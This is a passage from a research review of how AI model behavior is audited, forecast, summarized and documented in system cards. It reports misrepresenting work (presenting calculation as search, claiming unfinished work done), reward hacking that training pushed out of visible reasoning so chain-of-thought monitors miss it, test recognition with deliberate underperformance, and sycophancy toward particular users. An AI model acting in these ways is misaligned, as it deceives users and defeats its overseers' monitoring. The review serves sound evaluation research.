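The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, the first three tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them well.

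User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, helped reveal a behavior that would be hard to guess. Some models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When sampled this way, these models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the investigator found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

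Petri lowered the overall success rate, but it helped with some behaviors. Adding Petri raised the number of runs in which the investigator identified models that give in to mistaken users from 17 to 41 of 64. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard seeds mostly involve high-stakes chances for sabotage, and the investigator spent much of its effort following up on those instead of exploring on its own. The result is a fair criticism of the standard seeds in Petri's first version, but it is weaker evidence about Petri with seeds written for the purpose.

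The success rate also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might do better. For now, an audit that finds no problems is weak evidence that the model has none.

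In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that makes a model report behaviors it has learned. This requires access to the model's internal numbers, which outside auditors often don't have.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Invented scenarios can show that a behavior is possible but not how often users will see it. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts with real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and OpenAI searches separately for new ones. After release, OpenAI repeats the measurement on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

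Williams and colleagues tried this on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and covering 20 kinds of misbehavior. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates, although the forecasts used a method they had improved after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Among the rates that changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, covered some of the same types of prohibited content. For those types, the simulation was right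 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are thousands of times more common than others, so any method that gets the rough size of each rate right will produce a high correlation. A fairer test is to compare the simulation with the simple guess that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this guess for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no better overall. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least half, but developers don't know in advance which rates will change that much.

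The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to fix. The method did better at finding new behaviors, and would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

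The same judge measured the rates before and after release, so a consistent mistake would appear in both and the forecast would still look accurate. The comparison tests how well the simulated conversations match real ones, but not whether the judge is right about what counts as misbehavior.

Simulated conversations closely resembled real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and websites that change, and OpenAI can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems. In an experiment with its employees' coding tasks, another model simulated the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original files and past responses, a judge trying to pick out the real transcript did no better than chance.

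Simulated conversations are likely to miss very rare disasters. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore still uses tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behavior.

### Who can check the measurements?

Outside researchers lack access to OpenAI's conversations but can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found much larger errors for misbehavior linked to agents, such as claiming to have finished incomplete work. People rarely asked chatbots to do agent tasks when WildChat was collected.

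Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that had published Petri scores, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Rankings may therefore be much more stable than rates. Alternatively, both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as following instructions and not making things up. In that case, Petri's overall score is a weaker measure of rare, high-stakes behavior than one would expect from its scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

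Docent's developers argued in 2026 that settling questions like this requires public measurements that anyone can challenge. Companies publish some results about their own models, but their methods differ, and they rarely give enough detail for others to check the findings. New models also appear faster than any single group of evaluators can study them. The developers propose a shared system with open transcripts, where a reader could notice a behavior that the original evaluators hadn't counted. Someone who disagreed with a judge's rules could change them and rerun the evaluation with everything else the same. A psychiatrist could add more realistic conversations with vulnerable users without building the rest of the evaluation.

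The evidence on auditors and seeds supports much of the case for openness. One score more than tripled when the auditor got a related benchmark's summary and transcripts, which nobody could have discovered from the published score alone. But published scenarios can end up in training data and become easier for models to recognize. Evaluators could limit this by publishing their methods and old transcripts while keeping some new scenarios private.

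Users' conversations are the best source of realistic situations, but they will probably stay private because users haven't agreed to publish them. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI companies compare public datasets, collected with users' consent, against their private data and report how well the two match. Outsiders would then know which rates they can estimate themselves and which they must still trust companies to report.

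## Can a model's behavior be summarized in words that help people?

A Petri audit gives a developer dozens of scores and many transcripts. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with physics homework would probably rather read a few sentences about what it gets wrong. Language models can write such summaries cheaply, and researchers have devised several ways to check their accuracy. Fewer researchers have tested whether people make better decisions after reading the summaries.

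### Report Cards: describing one model

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarize how well other models handled a topic. The method works in rounds:

1. The writer model gets a few questions with the tested model's answers, and drafts an assessment.
2. It gets new questions and answers, and drafts another assessment.
3. If the two drafts are short enough together, the program joins them. Otherwise, the writer merges them.
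4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with more questions.

A finished card has about ten entries. When the writer got all the answers at once, its cards tended to be too general.

A good report card entry can predict a model's mistakes on new questions. One test question was how many ways there are to choose three playing cards of different suits. Llama 3 8B multiplied 13 × 12 × 11 and answered 1,716, but the correct answer is 4 × 13³, or 8,788. The model's report card, based on other questions, already included the line that it "struggles with combinatorial concepts".

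To test whether the cards were specific, Yang and colleagues gave another model two cards, along with two models' answers to a three-question quiz, and had it match the answers to the cards. Random guessing would be right half the time. They compared this with using a few sample answers from each model in place of the cards, and with a simple rule that matched the better quiz to the model with the higher overall score. These are some of the results:

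| Topic | Report cards | Sample answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Accepting harmful changes to its goals | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |

On the seven exam topics tested, the cards beat the overall score by at most 3 points. Much of the information in the cards may therefore have been about which model was stronger. The comparison is slightly unfair to the cards, because the overall-score rule relied on an answer key that the matching model didn't have.

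Sample answers worked much better on the two risk topics at the bottom of the table. Yang and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "As an AI language model" revealed the identity of some models. When they removed such clues, the cards did best, which is some evidence that the cards describe the substance of the answers more than the style.

The researchers also tested faithfulness, meaning whether the cards reflect a model's real ability. A judge model read pairs of cards and picked the stronger model in each pair, and the researchers turned its choices into chess-style ratings. These ratings matched the models' real performance better than ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. But a card can rank a model correctly and still be wrong about how well it understands a specific topic, such as Newton's third law.

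To test readability, 18 volunteers gave 230 ratings of excerpts from the cards. The average ratings for clarity, relevance and informativeness were all above 4 out of 5. Each volunteer saw an excerpt next to a relevant question and answer, and wasn't asked to use the card to predict an answer or choose a model.

### VibeCheck: describing how two models differ

Two models with similar scores can feel quite different to use. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) calls such a difference a "vibe" and describes it as a scale, such as formal to friendly. It gives GPT-4o batches of prompts with both models' answers and asks for scales that separate the two models. Two judge models then decide which answer is higher on each scale. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

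The program drops a scale if the judges' kappa is below 0.2, which is a lenient cutoff, or if the models barely differ on it. It measures the difference like this:

separation = (prompts where A is higher − prompts where B is higher) / all prompts

If model A is friendlier on 50 of 100 prompts, model B is friendlier on 20, and the rest are ties, the separation is 0.3. The program uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote each answer and which answer people preferred. It then looks for new scales in the pairs where it predicted the wrong model.

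Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to Chatbot Arena votes between Llama 3 70B and two rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and all three traits were associated with winning votes. The scales identified the model 80% of the time but were much worse at predicting votes. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that VibeCheck predicted 59.3% of votes, compared with 61.1% for a generic list of ten scales. VibeCheck did better only on writing, where it predicted 62.0% of votes and the generic list predicted 59.5%.

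In two other comparisons, VibeCheck predicted preferences less accurately than always picking the more popular model would have. Judge models, standing in for users, preferred Command X's summaries to a rival model's 71% of the time, but VibeCheck predicted only 61% of the preferences correctly. On math problems, the judges preferred GPT-4o to Llama 3 405B 76% of the time, and VibeCheck predicted 73% of the preferences correctly. VibeCheck therefore seems better at describing how models differ than at explaining why people prefer one of them. Dunlap and colleagues point out that people may also prefer an engaging answer because it is more accurate.

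VibeCheck can miss important differences too. In an earlier project, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the differences they had noticed, but it missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. Running VibeCheck again can also produce different scales.

### Using a model's internal features

Dunlap's thesis also covers a method that finds differences using a language model's internal activity, which Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder converts one layer's list into a much longer one, here with 65,536 entries, only a few of which are active at a time. Each entry, or feature, tends to respond to one concept, such as dogs. A language model labels a feature by comparing passages that activate it with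 passages that don't.

The features come from a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which processes the answers of the models under comparison. The program then counts how often each feature appears in each model's answers. This works even for models whose internals are secret, but it does not show what happens inside the compared models.

Jiang and colleagues found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. For example, when a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket, Grok 4 pointed out that there was no basket. Their method cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model compare the answers directly.

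The thesis also uses features to trace a model's behavior to its training data. In the training data for the model Tulu 3, prompts with features for math and lists tended to have responses with a feature for hope. The researchers read the examples and found math answers ending in "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts to test what triggered the phrase. Tulu 3 used it most on problems that had several parts and involved a character, including some coding problems, while a related Llama model never used it.

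### Wrong, too general or out of date

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the feature method with one similar to VibeCheck. Both methods described differences between models on 1,000 WildChat prompts, and a judge model checked the descriptions on 500 new ones, using two measures:

frequency = prompts where the described difference appears / all prompts

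accuracy = prompts where it points to the right model / prompts where it appears

Readers need both the accuracy and the frequency of a description. One model, which researchers had trained to give risky financial advice, got the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The description had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. A reader who saw only the description might expect bad advice in most conversations.

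The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the feature method's descriptions were often too narrow. When a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the feature method reported an increase in "pipe" and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. A description can also be too broad to act on, such as "produces better responses". *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes CompCon, a tool for image generators. It addresses this problem by also describing the prompts that bring out a difference. For example, the generator PixArt tended to add wet streets when the prompt described a desolate city.

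Testing descriptions on new prompts catches false ones but doesn't show whether any are missing. Another model in Kempf's study had been trained in a way that made it assume its users were women. Neither method detected this, because the assumption almost never showed in the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Both instead produced accurate descriptions of side effects of the training, such as shorter answers, which would have given a reader no hint of the assumption.

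Like model cards, summaries can go out of date when a developer releases a new version of the model. The share of Gemini answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two versions, and Google hadn't documented the change.

Models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers to abstract questions about their own behavior had an average correlation of 0.04 with how they behaved in tests. The correlation was 0.28 for a separate analyst with a record of the model's past behavior, and 0.53 for the average behavior of other models. A summary of one model should therefore have to predict its behavior better than the average of other models does.

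### Do descriptions improve people's decisions?

An accurate summary of a model's behavior may still not help anyone. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether summaries help in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, a study of 225 online workers. Each worker classified 30 items, either alone, with an AI's suggestions, or with the suggestions and short warnings, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

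The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one weak group and one of five from another. The warnings appeared automatically on items from the weak groups.

| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy with warnings, compared with no AI | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Very short reviews; reviews with many exclamation marks | About 14 points higher | People followed the AI more on ordinary reviews |
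| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No clear difference | People were already about 90% accurate |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher | People followed the AI on ordinary birds and corrected it on woodpeckers |

The overall gains come from comparing people who had both an AI and warnings with people who had neither, so they don't show how much the warnings themselves helped. No task showed a significant overall difference between the AI with warnings and the AI alone. With about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

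The woodpeckers provide the clearest evidence that the warnings themselves helped. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the warnings removed this disadvantage. The warnings helped because people could tell the two woodpeckers apart once they knew not to trust the AI.

In the review task, people didn't make good use of the warnings on the weak groups. Each review was either genuine or fake, so choosing the opposite of the AI's answer when it was 20% accurate would have been right 80% of the time. Someone who did this on the weak groups and followed the AI on ordinary reviews would have scored 26 out of 30, compared with 22 for always following the AI. The average participant scored below 22 even with warnings. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the AI. A warning such as "choose the opposite answer"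 might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

### From simulated AI to language models

In practice, users rarely get perfectly accurate warnings at exactly the right moment. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write rules about when to rely on real models. Their program finds groups of similar examples where people trust the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group, then revises the description using counterexamples from inside and outside the group.

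Teaching people these rules beforehand raised their accuracy at spotting traffic lights in noisy images by 5.2%. It had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Showing recommendations during the exam without teaching the rules first made people less accurate.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam result was so disappointing. They first checked whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching, using two measures:

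coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

On a set of school math problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five groups of problems with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning it got at least a third of each group wrong. These groups covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such group, which covered 11.2% of its errors. At least four of the five rules someone had memorized for GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore be of little use with GPT-4o.

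Useful patterns did exist, so Stringham and colleagues tested whether programs could find them. One method that simply prompted a language model came close to recovering the known patterns, but the method from Mozannar's study did not. Poor rules may therefore explain part of the earlier failure.

The choice of measure may explain another part. In Stringham's own user study, teaching people the known patterns helped them anticipate when the model would fail, but didn't make their final answers more accurate. Someone can correctly distrust a model's answer to a math problem and still be unable to solve the problem themselves. Anticipating failure is useful if the person can ask an expert or look up the answer, but a test that allows no outside help doesn't measure that benefit.

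Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that summaries help people use generative systems, but it used questions with known answers and models that are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have shown a similar benefit with current systems on open-ended work, where users would also have to recognize for themselves when a warning applies.

Many people already "vibe-test" models, which *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes as trying them on tasks that resemble their own work. Their impressions are subjective and hard to compare, but they are current and specific to what each person needs. To help them, a written summary would have to lead to better choices than a few minutes of trying the model, and none of these studies compared the two.

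## What do the system cards of generative systems leave out?

The company behind a chatbot usually publishes test results on its behavior in a system card. The card covers the whole deployed system, including its safeguards as well as the model. The leading companies' cards contain far more than most cards on Hugging Face, but a longer card doesn't always include what readers need to know.

### From two pages to more than ninety

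The 2018 model card suited a classifier with one task. A general-purpose model has hundreds of possible uses, and its score on a test can change with the wording of the prompt. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues point out in *EvalCards* (2025) that the original outline includes no instruction for developers to link each ability they claim to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. The outline also has no dedicated section for safety tests.

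A card that covers only the model would also leave out the safeguards around it. OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card, from March 2023, showed replies from an early version of the model beside replies from the launched version, so readers could see what the safety work had changed. Other companies now publish similar documents under names such as "model card", "model report" and "safety report".

For years, companies' commitments to publish these documents were voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

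By October 2026, Google was publishing much more. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes these parts:

| Part | Starts on page | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigations | 8 | Training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch |
| Misuse risks | 21 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| Misuse safeguards | 55 | How well they cover harmful requests and resist attempts to get around them |
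| Loss of control | 63 | Automation of AI research, ways the model could escape oversight |
| Alignment assessment | 90 | Cheating, exploiting loopholes in a task, going beyond instructions |

Most of the first 89 pages are about what the model could do in the wrong hands or without oversight, and how Google would prevent it. The alignment assessment is closest to behavior-based evaluation because it covers what the model tends to do. The two subjects overlap, since a model that recognizes a dangerous-capability test might deliberately do badly on it, which Google discusses in the chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

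### Why readers struggle to compare cards

In September 2026, the online publication Free Systems tried to fit the most useful facts about each leading model onto a trading card. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average.

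Length is one of the four problems they describe. Another is that the cards serve different purposes, with some devoted mainly to benchmark scores and others to safety tests or decisions about release. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) had found the same variation in five cards from 2025. Meta's card for Llama 4 emphasized its environmental footprint, xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and misuse, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered reward hacking and the model's own welfare. Readers may therefore find no common test for comparing how often these models flatter their users.

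The other two problems are with the tests. Many benchmarks have become so easy for leading models that their scores bunch near the top, and some of the most important properties are hard to measure, partly because models can recognize tests.

Two companies can also report results from the same benchmark in ways that make their scores hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. Google's card gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave experts' scores but no labeled confidence intervals.

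The choice of version even affected whether a new model seemed to have improved:

| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer (OpenAI's card) | 59% | 59% |
| Pick every correct answer (the test's makers, later) | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI stated in the system card that it had used the single-answer version, but did not explain how this might affect the result. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than the model before it. The single-answer version may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models, although the sets of questions also differed slightly.

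Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents system cards as trading cards, which makes them easier to browse. It now covers 28 models from nine companies, and the card for GPT-6 Astra pairs its best results with a note that the model still leaves much of the work in business tests unfinished. But summarizing two scores doesn't make them comparable if the companies ran different tests.

### What only the developer can disclose

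Outsiders can prompt a finished model, but they usually can't see the rewards used to train it, its earlier versions or everything it wrote while reasoning. OpenAI needed this kind of access to trace ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a training reward.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon contains a more serious example. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run wasn't part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

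| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for such words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had become more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

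Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run, though the experiment was small. In the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google now gives the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

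The finding matters for behavior-based evaluation because evaluators often use a model's reasoning as evidence. A developer could accurately report how often a model mentioned being tested and still mislead readers if training had taught the model not to mention it. Readers therefore need to know whether training put any pressure on the reasoning, and only the developer can tell them.

Developers can't avoid some gaps in a system card at release. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, didn't exist yet. Developers can include such results only by updating the card after release.

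### Evaluation Cards: tracing a score to its source

Test results appear in system cards, leaderboards, research papers and company blogs, each with its own format. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database that combines these results and flags what is missing. The database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations.

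The database replaces the usual trio of model, benchmark and score with a path of up to five steps. Take the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The database traces it like this:

MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced math → accuracy

The first step in the path is a group of related tests, and the second is the collection in which the score appeared, here one by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The next steps are the exact benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. The path shows that the 0.994 comes from part of one version of MATH. A score for the whole benchmark would have a different path, so a reader wouldn't confuse the two.

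Model names cause a similar problem. One source may call a model "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4". The database maps these variants to one identifier before it compares scores.

Each record then gets four kinds of flags:

- whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing
- how much of the benchmark's documentation exists
- who reported the score, and what known risks the benchmark has
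- whether scores differ between setups or between organizations

Researchers see the names of the missing settings, while other readers see a plain explanation, for example that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. Reuel and colleagues want to make omissions visible and leave readers to judge them, without grading the records or setting a pass mark.

### What the audit found

The first flag applies to 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, because they lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The cap on answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature from 93.9%. These settings can affect the score. With a low cap, for example, a model may be cut off before it reaches its answer. The records for agent tests never included the plan for the evaluation or the limits on it.

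The standard was also lenient because it didn't require information about hardware or the random seed, a number that lets someone reproduce a program's random choices. So even the remaining 3.5% of results might be hard to repeat exactly.

For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both developers and outsiders had reported scores, outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers' records contained none. The zero calls for some caution, since a company may have published a setting in a long PDF that never made it into the database. But a reader who relies on public score tables wouldn't see that setting either.

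The benchmarks themselves were thinly documented too. The median benchmark's documentation had 10.7% of the information in the team's 28-field outline, or about three fields. Documentation nearly always included scores but often left out a benchmark's purpose and limits.

Finally, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, so readers have no second measurement to check it against. That party was often an outsider. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs involving agent benchmarks and 0.8% of those involving safety benchmarks.

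The audit found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter. Many of those pairs probably have no metric in common, so their scores can't be compared. The higher figure is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores differ, but it comes from a small and perhaps unusual set of results.

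Some of these disagreements may be due to chance. The 5% threshold is the same for benchmarks of every size. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, two runs under identical conditions will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a gap that size would almost certainly have another cause, such as different prompts. Because the settings are usually missing, readers often can't tell which explanation applies.

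### EvalCards and STREAM

Two other proposals set out what developers should report. The EvalCards of Dhar and colleagues, which are separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards, are short summaries that help someone choose a general-purpose model. They are based on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. A card lists the languages tested, then gives each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method, followed by safety results and outside risk assessments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, but in much more depth, to help specialists decide whether to believe a safety claim. Its checklist has 28 criteria in six categories, and asks for details such as how the developer prompted the model, how human experts did and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

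The fixed outline of an EvalCard makes missing information easier to notice. The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, lists 63 languages and 11 capability scores, but its sections on safety and outside assessment are empty. A reader of the original documentation might not notice that this information was missing.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the three cards from spring 2025. The best-documented test in OpenAI's card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in Anthropic's met 11 of 23. No test in Google's met more than 5. Seven criteria weren't met by any card. No company gave a sample question, for instance, or fully explained how it had tried to get the model's best performance. One of Anthropic's tests consisted of 33 private questions on biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether answering them required planning or only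 recall.

Missing comparisons can matter more than missing details. Google's system card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and close to them on the other three. In one of these comparisons, the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

These cards came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them for being unusually detailed, so the results reflect better-than-average reporting in early 2025. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a poor test could score well if it is fully documented.

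Parts of STREAM would also apply to measured rates of behavior. Its checklist covers which model graded the answers and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people. Such a comparison would have caught the problem with Beesetty's judge. A card that reports a rate from a tool such as Petri or Bloom should also name the auditor, publish or describe the seeds, and estimate how often the model recognized the test. STREAM has no items for these, since a benchmark with fixed questions has no auditor.

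### Scoring the companies

Transparency indexes turn disclosures into a score for each company or model. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a project that began in 2023, a company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators. For one indicator, a company must disclose the name of any program it uses to collect web pages and how site owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google this point because Google had published both, regardless of whether the practice is a good one.

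The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't mean that each company became 18 points less open. Companies tended to publish results on capabilities and risks, but less often explained their methods, involved outsiders or reported whether test questions had appeared in the training data. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. According to the Index, this is because large companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to aim for high ones.

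The AI Transparency Atlas scores models instead of companies, and software does the scoring. For each item, a program searches the web for documentation, and three language models label what it finds as detailed, mentioned or absent by majority vote. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total score, critical risks for 20%, and hardware, software and energy for 5%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

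Mamirov and colleagues found that the largest gap was in the documentation of deceptive behavior. That item is worth 4 points per model, or 200 across all 50 models, and the documentation lost 148 of them. It also lost 124 of 200 points for hallucinations (statements a model makes up) and 116 of 200 for child safety. Sycophancy is worth only 2 points per model, half as much as the description of the model's architecture, so a company could leave it out with little effect on its score.

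The low cost makes it practical to repeat the exercise whenever a card changes, but the scores are only as accurate as the labels, and three language models can share a misreading, as Beesetty's two judges did. xAI's score looks especially doubtful. The Atlas put the company among the top scorers, at about 80%, while Campsie and colleagues write that no Grok model had extensive documentation until Grok 4.6 in August 2026. The Atlas also counts blog posts and other web pages, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company's rank seems to depend a good deal on who is scoring and what they accept as documentation.

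### What the law requires

Some documentation is now a legal duty. The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since August 2025. The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply, sets out what to record:

- the model's architecture, size, release date and license
- intended and prohibited uses
- how the developer trained the model, and on what data
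- the computing power and energy involved

Little of the form concerns the model's behavior. It covers how developers looked for bias in the training data, but it has no section for test results. The form also isn't public. Companies that build on the model receive some of the information, and regulators can request the rest.

Separate rules for the most powerful models cover behavior. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them and test them against deliberate attacks. The code's safety chapter also calls for a report to the EU's AI Office and lists a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, among the possible sources of risk. The public may see only a summary of that report or, in some cases, none of it.

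California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The report must list the model's intended uses, supported languages, types of output and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

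The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers help with making weapons of mass destruction and two kinds of model behavior: committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user. This part of the report does not cover everyday behavior, such as flattering users or claiming to have finished incomplete work. It also leaves out differences in performance between groups of people, which were the main reason for model cards in 2018.

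Neither the EU form nor the California report requires developers to publish the prompts, judge instructions or transcripts behind a result. A company can therefore comply with both and still leave readers unable to check how it measured a behavior.

### Letting outsiders check

Instead of publishing everything, a developer can give a few outsiders internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

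OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

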